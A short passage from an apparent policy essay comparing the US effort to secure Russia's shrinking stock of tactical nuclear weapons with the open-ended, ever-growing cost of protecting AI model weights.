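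The fourth condition was that the stock of weapons was shrinking. Russia had promised to destroy thousands of tactical weapons, and each one it dismantled was one fewer to guard, so American officials could plan for much of the work to end. AI developers, by contrast, keep training new models and running more copies of them. They can slow the growth by deleting old checkpoints and closing sites, but nobody has promised to have fewer frontier models in ten years. Whoever pays to protect weights should therefore expect to keep paying indefinitely, and upkeep was the part of the Russian programme that the United States managed least well.
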